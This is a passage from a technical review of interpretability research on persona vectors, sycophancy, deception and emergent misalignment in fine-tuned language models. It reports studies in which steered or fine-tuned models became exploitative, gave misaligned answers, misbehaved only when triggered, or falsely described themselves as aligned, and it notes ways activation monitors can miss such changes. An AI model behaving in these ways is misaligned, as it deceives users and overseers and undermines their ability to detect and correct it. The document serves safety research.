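| Claim credit for the team's work | Grandiosity | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Retaliate for a public insult | Aggression | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Let a colleague take the blame | Deception | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hide a car's defect from a buyer | Deception | 1.0 | 1.0 |

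On a separate questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the ability to recognise other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model knows the payoffs of two options and recommends one to a trusting partner. Steering did not change the model's recommendations in any of six scenarios. A system prompt that told the model to be deeply Machiavellian did not change them either, although it raised the average on the 12 situations to 4.83. The model also made the same recommendation when the researchers swapped the payoffs. The game therefore seems unable to detect deception in this model, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of steering.

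The two deception items are more informative. An average of 4.83 over 12 items is a total of 58 out of 60, so the two items together must have scored at least 8 out of 10 under the Machiavellian prompt. Their scores can therefore rise, but steering with the three features did not raise them. However, there are only two such items, and the model was rating its own likely conduct, not deceiving anyone.

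The boundary between the categories is also unclear. Berg and Lulla count letting a misunderstanding persist as exploitation, although it is close to deception, and it rose by 1.6 points. In a set of moral dilemmas, steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which is deceptive by most definitions. But the dilemmas are a less reliable measure. In dilemmas where the harm brings little benefit, the model's approval of harm rose from 20% to 48% with steering and to 40% with steering in the opposite direction, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the direction.

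Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected the model against lying more than against other antisocial behaviour. This is a guess, because they have no version of the model without that training to compare it with.

### A narrow feature and a whole trait

One objection to using this result here is that a narrow feature separates from other traits more easily than a trait vector does. A sparse autoencoder is designed to split activations into small features, and the three chosen features may not include the one for lying. A persona vector for evil averages over everything the model does when told to be evil, including deceiving people. Suppose the evil vector is the sum of four perpendicular parts of equal length, for manipulation, rule-breaking, recklessness and lying. Steering with the first three parts would leave lying unchanged, but the whole vector would still have a cosine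 of 0.5 with the part for lying.

A feature may also fail to change a behaviour because it has little influence on behaviour in general. Berg and Lulla tested three other features, which they chose by their labels: "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". At the same strength, these raised the model's scores on a personality questionnaire from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not raise its scores on the 12 situations. Weak influence can't explain the result for the first three features, which did change behaviour. But the result for the other three means that researchers can't rely on a feature labelled "deception" to represent the trait.

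The test is also one-sided, because Berg and Lulla report no feature that increases deception and leaves exploitation unchanged, which a double dissociation would require. Their result is best read as preliminary evidence that a model can become more exploitative and callous without becoming more willing to tell every kind of lie. If that holds, a high correlation between evil and deception vectors would come partly from prompts and definitions that combine the two traits, and a different definition of evil could lower the correlation.

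### What a single sycophancy vector measures

The persona-vector method makes a sycophancy vector from replies in which a model does whatever it takes to please the user. The vector is then a mixture. If $s_i$ is the direction for one kind of sycophancy, scaled to length 1, and $w_i$ is its weight in the examples, the cosine between the mixture and a deception vector $d$ of length 1 is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \cos(s_i, d)}{\lVert \sum_i w_i s_i \rVert}$$

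Suppose that the vector for agreeing with false claims has a cosine of 0.6 with the deception vector, that the vector for praise has a cosine of 0 with it, and that the agreement and praise vectors are perpendicular unit vectors. A sycophancy vector that combines the two with equal weights has a cosine of 0.42 with deception. If praise has three times the weight of agreement, the cosine is 0.19. Two research groups could report these different figures for the same model only because they chose different examples of sycophancy.

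Such a difference is likely, given the earlier account of agreement. If sycophantic agreement is $g - u$, it partly points from correct answers to wrong ones. At layer 25 of Qwen3-30B, where $u$ would be 93% as long as $g$, the cosine between sycophantic agreement and that direction would be 0.68. A deception vector probably also has a component along that direction, since its positive examples are statements that the model represents as false. A vector for agreement in general would point along $g$ alone and have a cosine of 0 with that direction. The heads that sycophancy and lying share were found using tasks with a right answer, so they too may concern only agreement with false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to deception open.

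Combining agreement and praise in one sycophancy vector could even change the sign of its cosine with evil. If agreement has a cosine of 0.1 with evil and praise has one of −0.3 because it is warm, an equal mixture has a cosine of −0.14. A cosine near zero could also come from two kinds of sycophancy that relate to evil in opposite ways.

Co-activation has the same problem. A mixed vector gives the same reading for a reply that endorses a falsehood and one that only compliments the user, if the two replies have equal components along their respective directions. But only the first might also raise the deception reading, so the correlation between sycophancy and deception would depend on how many replies of each type are in the sample. Even a model told to be sycophantic doesn't produce every kind of sycophancy equally often. Emotional validation was rare in the OLMo-3 continuations, for example,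 and more of it might have changed how that model's evil and sycophancy vectors were related.

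## Whether trait projections predict joint changes after fine-tuning

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues claim that the further fine-tuning shifts a model's mean activation along a trait vector, the more strongly the model shows that trait afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a strong correlation but gives no value for it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

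A second claim is that researchers can predict whether training on a dataset will instil a trait by first projecting the dataset's answers onto the trait's vector. *Concept Influence* (2026), a paper on tracing behaviour back to training data, also restates this claim. It reports higher accuracy from combining such vectors with gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model's weights.

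Both claims are about how a vector relates to its own trait, so they leave open whether the evil vector predicts evil behaviour any better than the sycophancy vector does. If it doesn't, a strong correlation may only mean that the model has got worse in general.

### Matching and non-matching pairs

To find out, researchers need many fine-tuned versions of one model. For version $m$, let $P_{m,s}$ be the projection of the fine-tuning shift onto the vector for trait $s$, and let $B_{m,t}$ be the change in the judge's score for trait $t$. The correlation across all the versions is

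$$R_{st} = \operatorname{corr}_m(P_{m,s},\, B_{m,t})$$

Pairing each of the four trait vectors with each of the four behaviours gives 16 correlations, four of which are between a vector and its own behaviour. If the vectors are specific, each behaviour should correlate more with its own vector than with the other three. If all 16 correlations are high, the vectors mostly track a change that the traits share.

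No independent study seems to have run this test in full, although suitable models exist. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on evil, sycophantic or hallucinating answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They scored behaviour with a measure from Chen and colleagues, which averages the possible ratings $s$ from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability $p_s$ that the judge model gives each one:

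$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_s s\,p_s}{\sum_s p_s}$$

This can detect smaller changes than a single rating. Sycophancy and hallucination scores were high across subjects, but evil scores were much lower. If evil scores barely vary between models, all the correlations with evil behaviour will be weak, including the one with the evil vector. A fair test therefore needs datasets that produce a wide range of scores for every trait.

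The result also depends on what text the models are reading when researchers record their activations. Let $m_0(y)$ and $m_1(y)$ be the mean activations before and after fine-tuning on a set of answers $y$. If each model reads its own answers, $y_0$ or $y_1$, the shift has two parts:

$$m_1(y_1) - m_0(y_0) = \big[m_1(y_0) - m_0(y_0)\big] + \big[m_1(y_1) - m_1(y_0)\big]$$

The first part is the change in how the model processes the same text, and the second comes from the change in what it writes. A model that has started to write threats may have a higher evil projection partly because the text it processes now contains threats, and the original model might have a similar projection on that text. To that extent, the projection describes the new answers but doesn't explain why the model writes them.

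Reading activations at the prompt avoids this problem, but these readings can diverge from behaviour. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to imitate advice people had written on Reddit. They found that this training could make the replies worse even as it became easier to tell from the prompt's activations whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical guidance.

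### Movement that follows from geometry

Some correlation between non-matching pairs is inevitable if the vectors overlap. If the evil and sycophancy vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and fine-tuning moves the mean activation 4 units along the evil vector, the projection on the sycophancy vector rises by 4 × 0.5, or 2 units, whether or not the model becomes more sycophantic. Two projections that rise together may therefore reflect only the overlap between their vectors.

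Researchers can correct for the overlap by writing the shift as a multiple of one vector plus a multiple of the other. If both vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, and the projections are $p_a$ and $p_b$, the multiple of the first is

$$\frac{p_a - c\,p_b}{1-c^2}$$

In the example, this gives (4 − 1) / 0.75 = 4 for evil and (2 − 2) / 0.75 = 0 for sycophancy, which matches the actual movement. The correction becomes unreliable when the vectors are very similar. At a cosine of 0.9, the denominator is 0.19, so an error in one projection becomes about five times as large. The correction also can't detect a shift along a third direction that partly aligns with both vectors, and would divide that shift between evil and sycophancy.

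### How much a second projection adds

A partial correlation addresses the same problem through behaviour. It measures how strongly two quantities are related after removing what a third can account for. In an invented example, the evil projection correlates with evil behaviour at 0.9 across many fine-tuned models, the sycophancy projection correlates with evil behaviour at 0.7, and the two projections correlate with each other at 0.75. The 0.7 might suggest that the sycophancy vector is a good warning sign for evil. Holding the evil projection constant leaves

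$$\frac{0.7 - 0.9 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.75^2)}} = \frac{0.025}{0.288} \approx 0.09$$

The sycophancy projection adds almost nothing to the prediction of evil behaviour once we hold the evil projection constant. If we instead hold the sycophancy projection constant, the partial correlation between the evil projection and evil behaviour is still about 0.79.

The partial correlation for sycophancy is sensitive to small errors in the inputs. It would rise from 0.09 to 0.46 if the two projections correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.75. It is also subject to sampling error, and with 20 fine-tuned models its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.5. A convincing test would need far more than 20 models, and they would have to differ in more than the strength of a single kind of training.

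A partial correlation well above zero can also mislead. Suppose evil behaviour depends entirely on one general disposition, which both projections measure with some error. The evil projection correlates with the disposition at 0.9 and the sycophancy projection at 0.8. If their errors are independent, the two projections correlate at 0.72, and the partial correlation between the sycophancy projection and evil behaviour, controlling for the evil projection, is 0.50. The sycophancy projection adds information only because the evil projection measures the disposition imperfectly. Researchers would need to know how reliable both projections are before concluding that sycophancy contributes independently.

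### Eight projections after training on wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest to a cross-trait test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To vary how wrong the answers were, they had the model rewrite its wrong answers three times, making them worse each time, and sorted the results into five levels. In an example from a smaller model, the lowest-level answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the highest-level answer has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained control models on correct answers to the same kinds of question.

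Each fine-tuned model then answered 50 neutral questions, and the researchers projected its activations onto vectors for evil, callousness, manipulativeness, Machiavellianism, dishonesty, overconfidence, sycophancy and hallucination. Projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism vectors increased most, and they increased more when the training answers were more wrong. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions also became more common, rising in mathematics from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest.

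This agrees with the general claim that projections and bad behaviour rise together, and extends it to a newer model. But the study reports only rates of misaligned answers, without separate behavioural scores for dishonesty, sycophancy or evil, so it can't compare matching and non-matching pairs of projections and behaviours. The design would also produce correlations between almost any two effects of the training. If wrongness increases both the dishonesty projection and misaligned answers, the two will correlate across the five levels even if they are otherwise unrelated.

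Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tested whether trait projections could predict misalignment before fine-tuning. They ran the 20 datasets, one for each level in each subject, through Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning it and projected the activations onto the same eight traits. Within a subject, the dishonesty projection usually rose with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Across all 20 datasets, however, its correlation with later misalignment was only 0.05, compared with 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for Machiavellianism.

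Dishonesty projections predict poorly when the subjects are pooled because the subjects start from different levels. The sports datasets, for example, had below-average dishonesty projections even when their answers were very wrong. A developer could use the dishonesty vector to rank two sets of trivia answers but not to set one threshold for all training data. The better result for Machiavellianism may not hold for a new subject, since it comes from only four subjects and the study singled out this trait from eight traits.

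### The same falsehood in two datasets

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also ran an experiment that held the content of the training data nearly constant. They took 12 facts the model knew and made two false datasets for each. For the first, they told the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of a false claim, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union, and never to admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both datasets consisted of ordinary questions with answers that assumed the same falsehood.

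The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. But when the researchers projected the datasets for seven of the facts onto the trait vectors, the two kinds had similar averages on every trait, including evil. Both kinds scored higher than true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The projections therefore distinguished false answers from true ones but did not predict how much misalignment the training would cause.

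The results for individual facts are less uniform. The more harmful dataset had a higher sycophancy projection for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Its dishonesty projection was clearly higher for only four, and for three facts the evil projection was higher in the less harmful dataset. The sycophancy vector thus ranked the datasets by later misalignment better than the evil vector did. The full test is designed to detect this kind of mismatch, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The instruction to assert a claim and never qualify it is already a demand for compliance, so the sycophancy vector may be responding to how they generated the data.

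A classifier applied after training predicted misalignment better. It measured how much more strongly the model still represented the true version of a fact as true than the false version. This difference correlated with misalignment at 0.96 among models trained on the first kind of dataset. Among those trained on the second kind, the correlation was 0.80, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

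A model that makes a false claim while still representing the true fact is deceptive, not merely wrong. The dishonesty and hallucination vectors did not reliably separate deception from error in the training data. This is understandable, since the false claims are the same in both cases and the difference is in what the model represents as true after training.

### Joint changes in behaviour

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) did not measure projections, but it found that training on one trait can affect others. It fine-tuned models on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy and tested them on a separate questionnaire that covers all three. The model trained on psychopathy scored 3.58 for psychopathy and 3.44 for narcissism. The one trained on narcissism scored 3.69 for narcissism and 3.36 for psychopathy. Both models scored highest for Machiavellianism,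 which neither was trained on.

These scores were measured after training, though, so Machiavellianism may be highest because it started highest. The change from the original model's score on each trait would be more informative. Even then, the link between the traits could come from associations in the training text, since the traits also overlap in people.

### Fine-tuning as constant steering

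Trait vectors would be well suited to predicting the effects of fine-tuning if fine-tuning worked by adding one constant vector to the activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that it sometimes works in nearly this way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In one task, they trained the model to choose the risky option in scenarios where that option was never labelled as risky, then tested whether the model would describe itself as a risk-taker.

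The researchers confined the correction to one layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine near 1 in absolute value, so the correction pushed the activations along nearly the same line regardless of the text. When the researchers trained a single steering vector instead, it worked at least as well as LoRA on most of their tasks.

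Absolute cosine similarity ignores a vector's length and sign, so the push could still have been stronger at some tokens than at others, or even reversed. When Wang and colleagues extracted the average direction from a LoRA correction and used it as a fixed steering vector, it produced the learned behaviour less consistently than LoRA. In other tasks, they added a steering vector only at certain tokens, such as the code name when teaching the model which city "City 12345" stood for.

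A more serious problem for trait projections is that training may not produce the direction researchers expect. For the code names, the obvious steering vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference, and retraining from a different random start gave quite a different vector. If the same is true of traits, a model could become sycophantic while its projection on the sycophancy vector hardly changed. Learning a name may differ from learning a disposition, so this result is a reason to test the assumption for evil and sycophancy, but not evidence that it fails for them.

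A constant vector can also have effects that depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Although they added the same vector every time, the model chose correctly in nearly all new examples of the same kind. (The model did not learn to report that it had such a trigger, whether trained with the vector or with LoRA.) Projections taken on neutral questions might therefore look the same for a model that misbehaves only when triggered and for one that never misbehaves.

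Results on mathematical reasoning also suggest that one vector is not always enough. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors achieved most of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. The paper attributes this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream.

The training method can reverse the sign of a projection. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5 on insecure code with LoRA moved its activations towards a direction linked to broad misalignment, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved them away. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which summarises this work, says that steering a full fine-tuning run further away from the direction raised misalignment from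 about 24% to 51%. A monitor calibrated on LoRA models would therefore have shown improvement as the model became more misaligned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA, so their results may not extend to full fine-tuning.

### Prompted and fine-tuned traits

Using trait vectors from prompted models to study fine-tuning assumes that prompting a model to show a trait changes its activations in similar ways to training it to do so. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) offer some support for this in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that were high or low in one of the Big Five traits. Then they gave a personality questionnaire to the fine-tuned models and to the original model with a prompt describing the personality. The cosine similarity between the fine-tuned and prompted models' activations stayed above 0.90 at every layer. Without the prompt, the original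 model's activations became less similar to those of the fine-tuned models in deeper layers.

The prompt therefore seems to bring the original model closer to the fine-tuned one. But a cosine of 0.90 is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it compares whole activations rather than differences from a neutral model. If two activations share a component of length 5, and each has a trait component of length 1 perpendicular to it but in opposite directions, their cosine is still (25 − 1) / (25 + 1), or 0.92. Subtracting the original model's unprompted activation from both before comparing them would be more informative. Researchers could then check whether a prompt for extraversion resembles fine-tuning for extraversion more than fine-tuning for agreeableness.

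Sun and colleagues also compared the changes in the models' weights and found that fine-tuning for different traits can have shared effects. They subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model to make ten "personality vectors", one for the high end and one for the low end of each of five traits. The vectors had cosines above 0.3 with one another. Subtracting a vector for low extraversion from the original model should make it more extraverted, and Sun and colleagues write that subtracting the low-trait vectors raised the scores. In their table, however, the scores fell for all five traits, from an average of 3.50 to 2.95. Subtracting the high-trait vectors lowered the average to 2.06.

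The shared part of the vectors could explain this. Sun and colleagues say that each vector includes general features of conversation and emotional expression, and that subtracting one can make the model answer with disclaimers about having no feelings. Any two of these fine-tuned models may therefore have changed in similar ways for reasons unrelated to either trait. A study of evil and sycophancy would need control models trained on neutral dialogues in the same format, so that researchers could subtract the effects of the format.

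Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether projections follow the strength of a trait, but they varied prompts and did no fine-tuning. For each of eight traits, a language model wrote 25 system prompts, five for each level from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the prompts through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, projected the activation at the last token onto the trait vector, and measured how much of the variation in the projection the requested level explained.

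| Trait | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Karny and colleagues say the result for hallucination is weak because models are hard to make hallucinate consistently on request. But with 25 prompts, the 95% interval around 0.34 runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.63, so hallucination may be no harder to measure than sycophancy. The figures may also be slightly too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit to these same prompts. Shorter prompts also gave larger projections for the same content.

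The regressions compare each projection with the trait level the prompt requested, not with how the model behaved. They also test each trait's projection only on that trait's prompts, so they don't show whether asking for more toxicity would also raise the sycophancy projection. Projecting the activations from all 200 prompts onto all eight vectors would test this without fine-tuning and give a first estimate of how much the projections move together when only one trait is meant to change.

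## Whether different harmful fine-tunes move a model the same way

Trait projections start from a named trait, but researchers can also extract a direction from the behaviour of a model that has become misaligned. This misalignment direction is the mean activation over the model's misaligned answers minus the mean over its aligned answers. If every harmful dataset produced the same direction, a developer could monitor that one direction instead of separate vectors for evil, deception and other traits.

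### Similar directions from different kinds of advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets have very similar misalignment directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found slightly lower values in six fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The directions from three of these models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other. The directions from two others, one trained on harmful legal advice and one on harmful security advice, had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the direction from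 the medical model.

These models nevertheless described themselves differently. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on more than 90% of test questions. A model that wrongly describes itself as aligned is deceptive only if it represents itself as misaligned, which the study did not establish.

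A high cosine between two misalignment directions also doesn't show that training changed the two models in the same way. With $m_0$ and $m_1$ again standing for the mean activations of the original and fine-tuned models, the misalignment direction has two parts:

$$m_1(y^{\text{mis}}) - m_1(y^{\text{al}}) = \big[m_0(y^{\text{mis}}) - m_0(y^{\text{al}})\big] + \text{change due to training}$$

The original model presumably distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, so the part in brackets may be large. Suppose this part has length 3 and is the same for two fine-tuned models, and training adds a part of length 1 to each model's misalignment direction. If all three parts are perpendicular, the two directions have a cosine of 0.9, even though the changes from training have nothing in common. Running each model's answers through the original model would show how much of the similarity was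 there before training.

### Insecure code and the format of the data

Li and colleagues tested whether the directions would agree for data that isn't in the form of advice. They used insecure code and unusual but harmless tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical advice and the tastes as programming exercises with the same content. The table gives the cosines between the resulting misalignment directions.

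| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
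| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice, tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction for bad medical advice is closer to the direction for odd tastes than to the direction for the same advice written as code. Format therefore seems to matter more than subject, possibly because models trained on code answer ordinary questions in a different style when they misbehave, and the difference of means includes that style.

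Noise could also lower the cosines. The same content produced less misalignment as code than as advice, by 52.5% on average, so there may have been fewer misaligned answers to average over. But noise could reduce a true cosine of 0.8 between the medical and insecure-code directions to about zero only if one of the measured directions were almost entirely noise.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing one hardly changes the projection on the other at that layer. The increase must therefore have another cause. Li and colleagues don't report results for removing a random direction. The rate also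 counts only coherent answers, so it could rise partly because more answers became coherent. Still, the result is a clear reason not to use one model's direction to repair another.

Even within a single model, the misalignment direction predicts behaviour unevenly. Li and colleagues paraphrased questions or added random tokens to the end of them, then checked whether changes in the projection onto this direction predicted changes in how evil the answers were. The rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.69 over six tests. A direction fitted to predict evil scores did better in every test, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

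Models trained on code and on advice may still share a narrower feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training. A "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and steering with it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. A shared feature is compatible with the low cosines in Olmo. If two misalignment directions share a part of length 1, and each also has its own part of length 3, with all three parts perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the directions is only 0.1.

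### The same data and two training methods

The training method matters too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and the two methods moved the model opposite ways along the misalignment direction. The cosine between the fine-tuning shift and that direction was 0.17 with the smallest LoRA correction and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. LoRA at low ranks led to 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning led to 0.3%.

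Even the positive cosine, 0.17, is small. Its square is about 0.03, so only about 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the misalignment direction. A projection onto this direction would not measure most of what training changed.

The direction affects behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to another that had only pretraining in common with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Drake and Eberstadt describe the underlying representation as partly shared between models rather than as a single universal axis.

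### A subspace found before fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tunes do move a model the same way, it may be because they rely on a representation the model already has. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training.

The model first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that answer twice, once under a system prompt that attributes it to "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once under one that attributes it to a cautious and helpful writer. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so the difference between the activations comes from the prompt's description of the writer, not from the answer's content. This avoids a problem with persona vectors, whose positive and negative examples are different texts.

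Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each question, the differences at 24 layers give 24 vectors, or 288 per domain. The four main directions among these vectors form the domain's *persona subspace*. Let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be four perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces for domains $a$ and $b$. Their overlap is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^{\top} U_b\rVert_F^2$$

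where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, with a range from 0.479 to 0.545.

This is 657 times the chance value, but chance is again too low a standard. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that varied in subject and found an overlap of 0.455 across domains. With prompts that varied in writing style, for example from formal to casual, the overlap was 0.801. The persona subspaces therefore overlap only slightly more than the topic subspaces and considerably less than the style subspaces.

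A formal register is much the same in medicine and in code, so style would overlap strongly across domains whether or not it had anything to do with persona. The high figure for style therefore doesn't show whether the persona subspace is itself a matter of style. A better test is whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for persona, one for style and one for topic, and computed the overlap between cores in the same way, dividing by 8 instead of 4. The persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both below 0.30, which Nadaf had set in advance as the highest overlap that would count as separate. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core.

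The remaining 0.182 is far above the chance value of 0.0016, so the persona core has some stylistic content. The result also depends on the chosen prompts. A different set of styles, such as blunt versus hedged, might capture more of the difference between reckless and cautious writers.

### Removing and adding the subspace

To test whether misalignment depends on these persona directions, Nadaf removed them from the activations at three layers during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it. As the strength increased, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

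This is stronger evidence than a cosine similarity, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before training and then intervened on it in both directions. But the removal was not selective, since the fine-tuned model's score for the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. Some of that drop occurs because the same alignment judge scores both outcomes. The removal may also have left the model unable to represent any bad character, which Nadaf did not test.

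The random control also has a weakness. The persona subspace may carry much more of the model's normal activity than a random subspace does, so removing it could disturb the model more. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36%, which suggests that a trained model has other ways to express misalignment. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA.

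Nadaf also compared the fine-tuning shifts of models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which tests for shared movement more directly than comparing misalignment directions. After a component common to all three was removed, their similarity was 0.90, against 0.11 for random LoRA corrections. However, random corrections are not the product of training, so models trained on *good* advice in the same format would be a better comparison. They would show how much of the shared shift comes from learning to give short, direct advice.

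If harmful datasets move a model the same way, mixing them should cause at least as much misalignment as using one. With the same total amount of text, a mixture of four harmful domains produced 26.9% misaligned answers, while single domains averaged 15.4%. The difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). A harmless mixture produced 1.0%, so variety alone does not cause misalignment.

These results are consistent with the low cosines for insecure code. Nadaf's code subspace comes from prompts about the writer, and it shows that the original model represents a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor somewhat similarly, but not that training on insecure code moves the model towards that representation. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more often than models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

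### Attention heads shared by three fine-tunes

Similar activations could still come from different parts of the model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the activations to attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the same kinds of medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original towards the misalignment direction at layer 23.

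Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Three random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average. The full rankings agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.60.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the same heads' outputs in the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers and, as a control, the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

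| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter for misalignment in all three models, most clearly in the financial and sports models. Coherence did not fall. The shared heads also have partly interchangeable effects. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced one model's three shared heads with those of another, the replacements had 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on how strongly the model preferred preset misaligned answers to aligned ones.

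Some of the agreement may come from the study's design. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions by running the models on the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model wrote, so the directions were likely to be similar from the start. They also used nearly the same training settings each time. They did not rank the heads for a model trained on harmless advice, so any advice training might change these heads. However, replacing the medical model's five heads in a harmlessly trained model barely changed its preferences. The study does not trace the heads of an insecure-code model, which would be the most relevant test for the dispute with Li and colleagues.

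### How misalignment relates to the four traits

The cosine between a misalignment direction and the vector for each trait would help connect these results with the trait vectors. No published study seems to report it for sycophancy, hallucination or deception, but there is one approximate figure for evil.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, one feature accounted for most of the misalignment. The paper compares this feature with an evil vector made by the persona-vector method, but labels the cosines "toxic persona" (0.171) and "refusal persona" (0.175). If the toxic persona is the evil vector, the cosine is ten times what chance would give but still small. The feature is also about as close to refusal, so the figure is poor evidence of a specific link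 with evil. A difference of means might be closer to the evil vector than this single learned feature is, or further from it.

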